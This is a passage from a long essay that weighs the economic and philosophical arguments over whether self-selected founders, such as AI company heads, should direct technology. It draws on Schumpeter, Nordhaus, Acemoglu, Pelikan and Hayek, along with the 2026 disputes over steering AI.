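# Should Self-Selected Founders Direct Technology? The Arguments and What Economics Can Settle

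## What the question is and why it is disputed now

The direction of technology is the mix of technologies that a society develops, as distinct from how much innovation it produces. In market economies, much of that mix depends on founders, people who start a technology company and keep real control over what it builds. No one appoints or elects founders; they choose the role themselves, and investors back some of them. Economists and political philosophers have long argued over whether this is a good way to decide what gets built, mostly before small audiences, but artificial intelligence has made the dispute public.

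In November 2025 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always wanted regulation. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

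Cooper's question had more force than it would for the head of a bakery chain, who is also unelected, because of what these two men decide and because few outside checks limited their decisions. Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their products for safety, so the companies were largely left to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

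In September 2026 the American government made that arrangement more or less official. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted it as the government formalising self-regulation after an alarming run of AI safety failures. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

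Founders do not simply do as they like, and one who wants to change course may be held back by rivals, investors and the president. That same month Amodei was saying "We need to slow down", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Trump, meanwhile, was threatening to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against AI companies that tried to slow development, as Austin (2026) recounts in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. The argument over the *60 Minutes* answer was still going a year after the broadcast, when Bolt (2026) discussed it in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* for the conservative site Townhall, under a headline presenting the article as an explanation of why the lack of an election was "OK".

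### The economists' statement

Economists entered the dispute collectively in July 2026 with a short public statement called "We Must Act Now". According to the accompanying press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the statement's organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (then on leave at Anthropic), and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

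The text has four sentences, according to the Daily Herald. The first three state that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster, and that it could eliminate a great many jobs and also greatly raise living standards. The last calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics of such powerful AI and to build the institutions "needed to steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

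More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and two days later the number was approaching 2,000. Axios (2026) noted that some of the signatories are usually far apart in their views: Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, the technology investors Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt, and former officials such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* also lists Jeff Dean of Google, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Noam Brown and Sarah Friar of OpenAI. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, did not sign.

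The organisers seem to have got all these people to agree on one statement by keeping it "tight and vague", as Axios put it. The statement proposes no policy and sets no timetable. UVA Darden (2026), the business school that announced Korinek's part in it, called it one contribution to an unsettled debate.

The statement is vague mostly because of the word "steer". The sentence says that economists, policymakers and technology leaders should do the steering, but it does not specify who should do what, and it does not mention voters. Founders who approve of what they already do can sign it, and so can regulators who hope to restrain them. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed, wants policy to redirect AI away from replacing workers. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, who mocked the statement, thinks policymakers would be steering before they knew what they were doing. People in this debate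 usually use "steering" more narrowly than the statement does, to mean changing the direction of technology through taxes, subsidies, rules or public funding while firms still do the innovating.

### Self-selected, elite, and two meanings of "direct"

Put in full, the question is whether a self-selecting elite of founders should direct technology. Three of those words need some care.

Self-selected founders choose the role themselves, without being appointed or elected, but investors and customers then decide which of them last. Amodei, for example, oversaw research at OpenAI, then left with six other employees and started a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. He didn't need anyone's permission, but he did need money and buyers. By the time of the *60 Minutes* interview, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and about 300,000 businesses were paying for Claude and supplying some 80% of the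 company's revenue, according to CBS News.

Under that filter, investors judge whether the company will make money, and customers judge whether the product is worth its price. Neither has to consider how the product affects other people. The filter also excludes anyone who would have been a better candidate but never started a company. Founders who pass it still have to satisfy investors and customers. In February 2026, Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which its safety work made harder to bear.

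"Elite" here is a neutral term for a small number of people with a large influence, whether or not they are clever or rich. Many founders are self-selected but not elite in this sense. The owner of a two-person software firm chose herself as much as Amodei did, but critics worry about concentrated influence, which she doesn't have. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy should have the keys*, written after running the National AI Office in the American government, argues that a handful of companies now control chips, cloud computing, models, applications and increasingly the content people see, which is more than any earlier technology firms controlled. Kornbluh is campaigning for tighter public control and words the claim accordingly, but the guest list for the September accord, which had six companies on it, gives the claim some support.

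"Direct" is the word that causes the most trouble, because people use it in two senses.

In the first sense, directing technology means choosing which risky projects to pursue oneself. For example, a founder decides that her company will make electric scooters and raises money from people who accept the risk. If she is wrong, she and her investors lose their money. People who dislike scooters can ignore hers unless customers leave them on the pavement.

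In the second sense, directing technology means setting a course that people cannot avoid even if they don't buy the product. Altman gave an example in October 2026, when he was explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict safety guardrails differs from Anthropic's. He said the company believes "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and the freedom it gives people, but should not accept "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). His remark concerns what everyone should accept, including people who neither invest in OpenAI nor use its products. Austin objected that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice, an objection that would not apply to a decision about subscription prices.

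Much of the disagreement about founders comes from taking an argument that is strong in one of these senses and applying it to the other. A defender starts from the sound principle that nobody should need a vote to start a company, and concludes that founders may decide how much risk from AI the public bears. A critic who rightly objects that a few people are making choices for everyone ends up claiming that a founder needs a mandate to launch a product.

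It is easy to confuse a private bet with a choice made for everyone because the boundary between them is not sharp. A messaging app, for example, begins as a private bet that anyone can decline. Some years later, every school and employer in town sends its notices through the app, and anyone who declines it misses them, although no one decided that the town must use it. A few early bets can also leave later developers with far fewer practical options because of path dependence, the tendency of past advances in a technology to make further advances in it easier. A rough test is to ask what someone would have to give up to have no part in a founder's choice. Avoiding a brand of scooter requires giving up almost nothing, but there may be no way to avoid a technology that changes the job market or the security of every computer network.

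The two senses also need different justifications. A founder needs only the freedom anyone has to try things within the law to place her own bets. Setting a course for others raises the question of legitimacy, which is the right to make decisions for other people. Evidence that founders have excellent judgement would help show that they can decide well, but it would not give them that right, just as being an excellent driver does not give someone the right to take a stranger's car.

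### Some economic vocabulary

Economists separate the rate of innovation from its direction. Suppose two countries spend the same sum on research and bring out the same number of new health products each year, but one produces mostly antibiotics and the other mostly dietary supplements. Their innovation has the same rate but a different direction, and a statistician who counted only products or spending would miss the difference.

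Sometimes a technology's direction is still open after the discovery. The chemistry that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia is used to make both fertiliser and explosives, so a society that wanted only fertiliser could not get it by choosing which research to fund. AI is partly like this. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that the capabilities that would help someone make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that could help make vaccines. In such cases, much of the direction depends on who may use the technology and for what.

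An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it. An antibiotic that cures one patient also spares the neighbours an infection, though they bought nothing. But its use helps resistant bacteria spread, which harms future patients. Neither effect appears in the manufacturer's accounts.

This is why an innovation has two returns. The private return is what it yields to the innovator. The social return is what it yields to everyone, innovator included. For a new fertiliser the private return is the maker's profit; the social return adds the farmers' gains and the cheaper food, and takes off the damage where fertiliser washes into rivers. The capture share links the two. It is the fraction of an innovation's social value that the innovator keeps as profit:

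private return = capture share × social return

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for the direction of technology. Suppose an antibiotic and a supplement cost the same to develop. The antibiotic would be worth $100 million to society, but its maker would keep only 5% of that, or $5 million. Sales would be low because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve. The supplement would be worth only $10 million to society, but its maker would keep 60%, or $6 million. A company that follows profit would make the supplement, and society would miss out on $90 million in value.

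The problem in this example is the gap between the two shares. If every innovator kept 5%, the antibiotic would earn $5 million and the supplement $500,000, and among projects of equal cost the most profitable would also be the most valuable. Too few projects might then cover their costs, but that is a problem with the rate of innovation. The direction of innovation goes wrong when capture shares differ between kinds of technology. A share can exceed 100% if harm to outsiders pushes the social return below the private one. If the harm outweighs all the benefits, the social return is negative and the share is no longer meaningful, though the project may still be profitable.

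A markup is the difference between a product's price and the cost of producing one more unit. If one more pill costs 10 cents to make and sells for a dollar, the markup is 90 cents. Many innovators use markups to recover the cost of research, which they pay before they sell anything. But a customer willing to pay only 50 cents won't buy the pill, even though supplying her would cost only 10 cents. A higher markup can therefore raise the innovator's profit while reducing the total value of the innovation.

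### Five answers

Five answers to the question of who should decide have serious defenders.

- **Bold founders.** People who start companies and keep control of them should choose what to build, including things that most others think foolish.
- **Competitive markets that nobody directs.** Many firms should try many things, and customers and prices should sort the results, with no founder or official setting the overall course.
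- **Markets steered by policy.** Firms should go on innovating, while governments use taxes, subsidies, rules and research money to shift them toward some kinds of technology and away from others.
- **The state.** Government should pick important goals itself, pay for the risky work of reaching them, and take a share of what comes of it.
- **Citizens.** The people who will live with a technology should have a direct say in its course, through votes or through bodies that represent them.

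## The case for leaving direction to bold founders

The case for bold founders is much older than the companies that now rely on it. Its defenders start by observing that most people think a new thing is a bad idea when someone has to decide whether to build it. So whoever builds it must be able to go ahead without most people's agreement.

### From Schumpeter to Palantir

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the argument its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911). He thought most businesses repeat what they did the year before. Entrepreneurs break the routine by carrying out "new combinations", such as a new product, a new way of making an old one, or a new market. Many people can see such possibilities, he argued, but few act on them, because that means overcoming their own habits and the resistance of firms that stand to lose and of bankers and customers who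 would rather wait. He called this a kind of leadership and doubted that money was its main motive. He thought entrepreneurs wanted to found a private kingdom, to win, and to make something.

By the time of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter had grown gloomier. He still believed that "creative destruction", in which new products and firms replace old ones, made capitalism rich. But he expected research departments and committees to turn innovation into routine work and leave the entrepreneur with little to do. Later admirers kept his heroic view of the entrepreneur but mostly dropped this forecast.

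Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, restated the case for start-ups in *Zero to One* (2014), written with Blake Masters. The title refers to making something new rather than more copies of what exists. Thiel thinks a great company rests on an important truth that few people agree with, and that its founder should escape competition by doing something nobody else can do. He asks the public to put up with founders who seem strange or extreme, though he warns founders against believing their own myth.

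The best-known recent statement of this case is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He calls the market economy a "discovery machine" and praises risk, variance and "leaps into the unknown". He says decisions belong with people who have local knowledge, and that slowing AI down would cost lives. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also attacks a worldview he describes as "unelected, and unaccountable" (quoted in Meyer 2023, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*). Anderson Cooper raised much the same complaint about founders when he questioned Amodei on *60 Minutes*. Andreessen could reply that founders answer to willing buyers. That is a good reply for a scooter company, but a weaker one for a technology that affects people who never bought it.

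Alexander Karp, who runs Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska take a different view in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They admire the independence of Silicon Valley's founders and engineers but complain that the industry has wasted it on photo-sharing, advertising and food delivery. They argue that engineers owe their country help with its defence, including military AI. Their complaint is a problem for the case for leaving direction to founders, which the book is usually read as supporting. If the freest founders in the world mostly chose trivial products, leaving the direction of technology to them did not produce a good direction, and Karp and Zamiska have to supply one themselves.

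In 2026, people on this side of the dispute mostly applied the old argument to AI and added little to it. On 1 January, Andreessen's investment firm reissued a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto. In October, Altman weighed boldness and caution in a similar way when he said the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits, though he made an exception for catastrophes. Amodei, however, wanted to slow down, which by Andreessen's reasoning would kill people. The principle of trusting bold founders doesn't help us choose between Altman and Amodei. Each could run his own company as he thinks best, but if one company slows down alone, the main effect is that it loses its lead to the others.

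### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that runs through these books has five premises:

1. New directions look wrong to most people at first.
2. Committees therefore reject them.
3. Founders risk their own money and reputation, which gives them a reason to take care.
4. Failures are cheap, and successes spread.
5. Society keeps nearly all of the gain.

The conclusion is that society does well to let founders choose, even when most people think they are choosing badly.

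Many good ideas looked wrong at first, but most ideas that look wrong are wrong. So the first premise is a reason to let people try unpopular ideas, though not to believe any particular founder who has one.

To illustrate the point about committees, suppose an odd but excellent project has a 30% chance of convincing any one person who examines it, and that people judge independently. A committee of five that decides by majority will approve it about 16% of the time. If the founder can instead approach five investors in turn and needs only one to agree, her chance is about 83%. But bad projects also get five chances. Whether that matters depends on how much is lost when a bad project is funded, and therefore on the fourth premise.

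Schumpeter himself denied the third premise, at least as it concerns money. In his account, an entrepreneur who fails may lose her reputation, but her lenders lose the capital. This fits modern start-ups fairly well. Founders give up salaries and years of their lives, but most of the money in a large technology company belongs to someone else. They are careful with it largely because they might never raise money again if they lost it.

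The fourth premise depends on losses being capped while gains are not. Investors who put $1 million into each of 100 companies can lose $100 million at most. If 99 of the companies fail and one becomes worth $1 billion, they have done very well, and rivals and customers can copy whatever worked. Thiel makes a similar point about venture funds, where the best investment often returns as much as all the others combined. But this reasoning holds only if the investors bear all the losses, and some failures harm everyone.

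### What Nordhaus's 2.2% measures

To support the last premise, Andreessen cites an estimate by the Yale economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value of their innovations. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

The estimate comes from Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Nobody can add up the social value of every invention, so Nordhaus used national statistics on productivity and profits. He reasoned that when a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it can hold its price a little above its new cost and keep part of the saving as extra profit. Rivals then copy the method, the price falls, and customers get the rest of the saving. If innovators kept a large part of the value they created, the profits of American business should have risen well above the normal return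 on capital when productivity grew quickly.

They hardly did. For American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain, and he judged that this slice then shrank by about 20% a year. In simplified form, the share of the whole gain that they keep is

capture share = a × d / (d + s)

where *a* is the slice they keep at first, *s* is the speed at which it shrinks, and *d* is the rate at which we discount the future, less the economy's growth. Suppose an invention saves $1 a year for good. With *d* at 9%, all those future savings are worth about $11.10 today. The innovator's slice starts at 7 cents and shrinks each year, so it is worth only about 24 cents. Dividing one by the other gives 2.2%. With a lower discount rate the distant savings count for more and the share is smaller still: at 3% it is about 0.9%.

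The figure depends on several assumptions. Nordhaus had to choose a normal return on capital, and because the extra profits are the small remainder after subtracting it, a modest change in that choice changes the answer a good deal. His method also credits productivity growth to innovating firms, whatever its source. If part of the growth came from university research, firms created less value than he calculated and kept a larger share of what they did create. The total does not subtract pollution and other harms that productivity statistics leave out. The data also end in 2001, before today's largest technology companies reached their current size.

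The 2.2% is only the profit beyond the normal return on capital. Customers also pay the ordinary costs of developing and making the product, which some interpretations of the figure leave out. An early example is Cafe Hayek's blog post *What a Bargain!* (2004), which interprets the figure as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit.

Even if the 2.2% average is exactly right, it gives little support to the case for founders in particular. Nordhaus measured all of American business in a period when salaried managers and corporate laboratories did much of the innovating, so his estimate would count a General Electric committee's invention the same way as a lone founder's. The average also can't show that innovators picked the right things to work on, because the share of value they capture may differ greatly between kinds of technology. Thiel himself, for example, compares Google with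 the American airlines in 2012 and says that Google created less value but captured far more of it, keeping about a fifth of its revenue as profit while the airlines kept a fraction of 1%.

The figure is good evidence that most of the benefit of past innovation went to people other than the innovators. Innovators were therefore responding to only a small part of the value at stake, which is a weak reason to trust profit as a guide. Economists usually take it as an argument for subsidising research.

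### Why a crowd needs some overconfident people

Economic theory offers a better argument for boldness than the 50:1 ratio does. Suppose investors choose in turn between technologies A and B, and each has private evidence that is right two times in three. Each can see the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If the first two choose A, the third should choose A even if her own evidence favours B, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred people may therefore choose A based on the evidence of the first two, who are both wrong one time in five when they agree.

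Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, use this sort of herding to explain why overconfidence survives. Someone who thinks too highly of her own judgement will choose B when her evidence favours B, whatever the crowd is doing. In the example, she will be wrong two times in three when she goes against the crowd, so she would do better to copy. But her choice gives the people behind her evidence that they would not have had if she had copied.

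This is one of the best arguments for founders who ignore good advice, but it implies that a society should want them only up to a point. Bernardo and Welch find that the best proportion balances the information that overconfident people reveal against how often they fail, and that it depends on the size of the group, the degree of overconfidence and the accuracy of people's private information. If there were no herd to learn from them, their failures would be a waste. A founder also reveals information only if she acts on her own evidence, and fifty founders who start the same kind of company because investors are funding it are themselves a herd, even if they feel bold.

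The judgement of actual founders is a separate matter. Preliminary results in *Overconfident entrepreneurs* suggest that overconfident founders add value on balance by spending more on innovation, although they also borrow from more expensive lenders.

### Why markets neglect the next technology

Herding is a problem of information, but rewards may also lead people to neglect a technology that everyone can see is promising. Acemoglu (2012) opens *Diversity and Technological Progress* with the example of cars. Until the 2000s, nearly all research in the transport industry went into petrol vehicles, although many people expected a large market for alternatives to develop.

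His simplest model has one inventor, two periods and two technologies, which we can call petrol and electric. Petrol cars sell now. Electric cars will sell only in the second period, and only if the market switches to them, which happens with probability *p*. Before the second period, someone else may improve on whatever the inventor has made and take her sales, which happens with probability *v*. If one period's sales of an improved car are worth 1, she can expect the following from a success:

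- petrol: 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)
- electric: *p*(1 − *v*)

Suppose the market has a 50% chance of switching to electric and a rival has an 80% chance of overtaking the inventor. A success in petrol is then worth 1.1 to her and a success in electric is worth 0.1, because by the time electric cars sell, someone will probably have built a better one. Society does not lose when she is overtaken, because the rival builds on her work and buyers get the improved version. If each improvement raises quality by 20%, the two successes are worth 1.58 and 0.58 to society. Petrol is therefore worth eleven times as much as electric to the inventor, but less than three times as much to society.

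Suppose that her chance of success in each technology rises with the square root of the time she gives it. She will then spend less than 1% of her time on electric cars, when about 12% would be best for society. These figures are illustrative, but Acemoglu shows that in the model she always spends too little time on electric cars, and that the gap widens as rivals become more likely to overtake her.

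People who do not think like the average investor can narrow the gap. Some inventors are unusually good at batteries, some are sure the switch is coming, and some just like the work. Acemoglu shows that a moderate increase in this variety can raise growth. But he has universities and independent laboratories in mind, whereas a profit-maximising company would move its battery enthusiasts back to petrol engines.

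Supporters of bold founders add that a founder with real control is the one person in business who can refuse that instruction. The natural example is Tesla, an electric car company founded in 2003, when the large carmakers were investing elsewhere. The claim is reasonable, but it depends on founders who care about something besides profit and on investors who let them pursue it. It is also more about experimenting than about setting a direction. In a later paper, *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu assumes that markets are best placed to experiment but argues that they can still systematically distort the direction of technology.

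It is unclear how much variety is enough. Acemoglu notes that very large differences between researchers could lead nearly half of them to work on technologies that nobody uses yet, which would not necessarily help growth, and that other mechanisms could make research too diverse. Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, doubts that fear of being overtaken holds back alternatives. He suspects that electric cars were slow to arrive because batteries were poor, and that better batteries needed a large group of talented researchers learning from one another. On this view, which he calls speculative, researchers are drawn to problems that rivals are also working on. If so, a few stubborn believers working separately would achieve little until somebody brought them together, which either a rich founder or a government could do.

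### Who can recognise a good founder?

Even if society needs a few unusually able people to make unusual choices, whoever has to find them may not be able enough to recognise them. Pelikan (1997) examines this problem in the working paper *Allocation of Economic Competence in Teams*. He defines economic competence as the ability to use information well in decisions about scarce resources. This ability is itself scarce, and people cannot transfer it to one another. Choosing competent people is one of those decisions, so it also requires economic competence.

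Pelikan assumes that people can recognise those less able than themselves but cannot tell apart those who are equally or more able. He then compares ways of choosing who will run an economy's businesses. In the simplest market, everyone starts with an equal chance to run a business with their own capital. In a more developed market, people invest in other people's businesses. Under government selection, voters elect an assembly, which chooses the entrepreneurs from among its members.

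Government selection does better at first. Even mediocre voters avoid people they can see are worse than themselves, so the winners are well above average. But later elections have the same kind of voters, so the results don't improve. Markets begin with many poor choices. In Pelikan's numerical example, an entrepreneur of average ability loses 2% of her capital each period, while one in the highest of seven grades gains 13%. Capital therefore shifts from the first to the second without anyone having to identify the best people. In the long run, the market does much better than the government.

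Pelikan's theory is the most interesting answer to the question of who chose the founders. He would reply that no person could have chosen them well, and that a process of elimination did. He admits that he cannot test the theory directly, because any measurement of competence depends on the competence of the person measuring it. His examples, such as Japan's fast growth under industrial policy and its later decline, are only suggestive.

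Pelikan also assumes, among other things, that luck evens out over time and that one entrepreneur's performance does not affect another's. The second assumption matters most here. Without spillovers, the people who make capital grow fastest are the ones society should want in charge. When there are spillovers, the market still selects for the ability to make capital grow, but that may no longer be the ability society needs. Pelikan himself sees a related danger, that financial markets may select for dishonesty where people cannot trust one another's promises.

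### Many founders or a few dominant ones?

All three theories favour having many founders. In Bernardo and Welch's, overconfident people are useful because others can learn by watching them. In Acemoglu's, inventors help by working on different things. In Pelikan's, able people are found because the market lets many try and those who do badly lose their capital. None of this supports giving a few founders lasting control over a technology, which is a serious objection in the case of AI, where a handful of companies run the leading projects.

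Defenders of bold founders disagree about monopoly. Andreessen writes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", so in his view a founder's dominance is either temporary or a sign that something has interfered with the market. Thiel wants founders to build monopolies, provided they do it by making something new. He argues, as Schumpeter did in 1942, that firms in fierce competition can think only about this year's margins, while a firm with large, secure profits can plan decades ahead. Google, for example, began working on self-driving cars in 2009 and paid for the work for years with money from its advertising business.

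Acemoglu's equations partly support this reply, though he does not use them that way. His inventor neglects electric cars because a rival will probably overtake her before they sell. If the chance of being overtaken falls from 80% to zero and nothing else changes, she will spend 10% of her time on electric cars instead of under 1%. That is close to the 12% that was best for society. A founder whom nobody can overtake has a reason to invest in technology for the distant future, because she expects to be the one who profits from it.

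But a founder's security from competition also harms society, because if nobody overtakes her, nobody improves on her work. And founders can fund a long bet with investors' money instead of large profits from an existing business. Palantir, which Thiel helped to start in 2003, did not report a full year of profit until 2023. Investors funded it for most of that time because they believed it would eventually make money, and they could have stopped.

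Once a founder can finance her bets from a dominant business, outsiders lose much of their power to stop her. Her fortune shows that she was right, or lucky, about an earlier technology, and she can keep spending it long after her judgement about the next one has failed. Pelikan warns governments against hiring the market's champions for a similar reason. No champion in markets or sport "has a tenure", but old champions in government office could keep new talent from emerging. Some founders have secured a kind of tenure within their own companies. Mark Zuckerberg owns a minority of Meta, but his special shares carry most of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him.

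## The case for competitive markets that nobody directs

Economists who defend undirected markets want founders to be free to start whatever company they like, but they don't expect founders to be right. In their view, a founder only makes a proposal. Customers accept or reject it, rivals copy or undercut it, and millions of these decisions together determine the direction of technology. Thiel hopes for a founder who sees an important truth and builds a monopoly on it. These economists would rather have many founders trying different ideas, with nothing to stop others from entering the market.

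### Knowledge that nobody can collect

The argument comes mostly from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who spent much of his career opposing central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that economic plans depend on facts scattered among many people. A shipping agent knows which steamer will leave half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. These facts change daily, and officials who compile statistics lose most of them because they have to lump together things that differ in quality and location.

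People still have to coordinate their plans, and Hayek thought prices let them do so. His example was tin. Suppose a mine closes and the price rises from $20 to $30 a kilogram. A can maker who could use another coating for the equivalent of $25 switches to it. A solder maker whose best substitute would cost $50 keeps buying tin. The remaining tin goes where it is hardest to replace, and neither manufacturer needs to know that a mine has closed.

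But prices leave out externalities. If the mine poisons a river and its owner owes nothing for the damage, both manufacturers keep buying tin at $20. Hayek's essay doesn't discuss harms of this kind.

### Competition as a way of finding things out

Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He said that holding a race would be absurd if we already knew the winner, and that competition between firms is likewise useful only where nobody can predict the result. He also thought that prices matter most because they show people what to work on, and only secondarily because they make people work harder, which is about as close as he came to a theory of direction.

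He acknowledged that we can't measure how much competition has missed if we don't know what there is to discover. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't, and he thought history had settled that comparison. This is a good argument against Soviet planning, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a free market and one with a carbon tax, since firms compete in both.

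Hayek also accepted that markets do not generally meet the needs most people think are important before they meet others. He thought a society could guarantee that order only by becoming a single organisation with one ranking of goals.

In the lecture, Hayek said that competition uncovers temporary and local facts, while science looks for general ones, and he explicitly set aside competition's role in technical progress. In 1945 he had allowed that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though somebody would have to choose them. So people who cite Hayek to show that markets pick the right technologies are extending his argument. The extension is reasonable when the unknown is what customers want or what a factory can make cheaply, but much weaker when the unknown is whether a line of research is dangerous.

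Israel Kirzner, an economist at New York University, tried to explain who makes the discoveries in a market. In his *Entrepreneurship and the Market Approach to Development* (1971), the entrepreneur notices an opportunity that everyone else has missed. She might see that the materials and labour for a pair of shoes cost $40 while the shoes would sell for $60. She starts making them, others follow, and the gap between cost and price closes. Her role is humbler than that of Schumpeter's entrepreneur, who disrupts a settled economy, because the gap was there before she arrived and someone else could have found it.

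This is harder to apply to new technology, because nobody can look up the 2035 price of a product that doesn't exist. In *Creativity and/or Alertness*, Kirzner (1999) granted that Schumpeter had described the psychology of real entrepreneurs accurately, and that planning for the future takes boldness and imagination and may partly create the future being bet on. But he still thought the essential thing was noticing a gap between two prices.

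Some sympathetic economists doubt that alertness is enough to correct a market's errors. Boettke (2017) opened a discussion of Kirzner's work with *Israel M. Kirzner on Competitive Behavior, Industrial Structure, and the Entrepreneurial Market*. In that discussion, Mario Rizzo objected that an alert person can also profit by selling an overpriced asset to someone who overvalues it, which leaves the error in place. Peter Klein noted that Kirzner's entrepreneurs can miss profits but never make losses. Klein thinks markets work mainly by ruining people who pay too much for resources, which resembles Pelikan's process of elimination. If Klein is right, a market corrects a bad technological bet only after people have spent the money.

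### The objections to steering AI

In July 2026 these old arguments reappeared as objections to "We Must Act Now", the economists' statement on AI. Cochrane wrote that he was glad no "policy maker" had steered the steam engine and that the people who steered nuclear power had "destroyed it". In remarks that Axios quoted, he added, "Preemptive dirigisme [state direction of the economy] is killing tech in Europe."

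He made the argument more fully on a Cato Institute podcast, where he said that economists who want to regulate something should first identify a market failure, then show how a rule would fix it, and then ask how the rule itself might fail. He complained that the signatories had done none of this. He expects officials to slow a technology down to protect somebody, as cities protected taxi drivers from Uber and may now protect Uber drivers from driverless cars. He thinks that if governments had to approve AI models before release, they would use that power to censor the models.

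Cochrane would instead deal with problems as they appear. He argued in an earlier essay that if the consequences of AI are unforeseeable, regulators can't foresee them either (The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprinted the essay's conclusion). He would rely on competition, the courts, the press, universities and voters.

Cochrane's historical examples support his case less clearly than he suggests. The British Parliament did intervene in the steam engine's development when it extended James Watt's patent in 1775. The extension lasted until 1800 and restricted what rival engineers could build. Governments also largely created the nuclear power that they were later accused of destroying. America's first large civilian nuclear plant grew out of the navy's reactor programme. Cochrane makes exceptions for basic research and for the government's advance orders of mRNA vaccines.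 Given those exceptions, he and the signatories disagree about how often steering works, which a few anecdotes on either side can't settle.

Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, also declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), he objected to "upstream governance", meaning rules that governments make before they know a technology's effects. He rewrote the statement to ask for the ability to respond quickly to whatever challenges AI brings. That approach is sensible if harms appear gradually and governments respond to them. One reader replied that Congress had still done nothing about social media's harm to children after more than a decade.

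### If nobody can foresee the uses

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) makes a more specific objection in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*. The statement calls for AI that "complements humans", but Smith thinks inventors cannot aim for that because a general-purpose technology has too many uses. Watt could not have listed most of the uses of steam power in 1765, so he could not have known whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that it would soon replace radiologists, but hospitals then hired more of them. Smith concludes that a panel of experts would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random.

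An inventor is in a poor position to know whether an invention will increase or reduce the work available to people. Brad DeLong, an economist who reposted Smith's essay and partly agreed with it, lists what one would need to know, including how much more people buy as the price falls and how much labour each unit then takes. Suppose AI cuts a radiologist's time per scan by 40%. If hospitals order twice as many scans because they are cheaper, the total work for radiologists rises by 20%. If they order only 50% more, it falls by 10%. With the same software, the result depends on the demand for scans, which the designer neither controls nor knows much about.

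If Smith is right, founders can't direct technology toward good jobs any better than governments can. He says the same about technologists, whose predictions of mass job losses he thinks have been wrong so far. A founder who says her company is building AI that will help workers is making the kind of forecast Smith thinks nobody can make. His argument therefore supports markets that nobody directs, and people who use it to defend a particular founder's vision have misunderstood it.

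It also weakens Smith's own suggestion that the AI that companies are building now may already be close to the best for workers. His evidence is that young and prime-age Americans were about as likely to have jobs in July 2026 as before ChatGPT, and that companies adopting AI hired more than others in their industries. The first fact is about the AI of the past few years, and the second may partly be because growing companies adopt AI sooner. Neither is a forecast, and if forecasts are worthless, nobody knows that leaving AI development undirected will turn out well.

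Smith's claim is also too strong when applied to narrower products. The designers of a call-centre system know whether it suggests answers to a human agent or talks to the caller by itself, even if they can't predict total employment in call centres. And some effects are easier to foresee than effects on jobs. Smith himself calls AI a very severe security threat and wants action on it, so he must think somebody can foresee enough to act.

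### Is buying a product consent to it?

The statement also calls for AI that "benefits society". On the podcast, Cochrane asked who decides what benefits society, and contrasted people who spend their own money on something with officials whom a political movement may have captured. He implied that customers have already approved a technology by buying it, and that their approval is more sincere than a vote because it cost them money.

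This works well for the electric scooter, whose buyer knows roughly what she is getting and bears most of the consequences.

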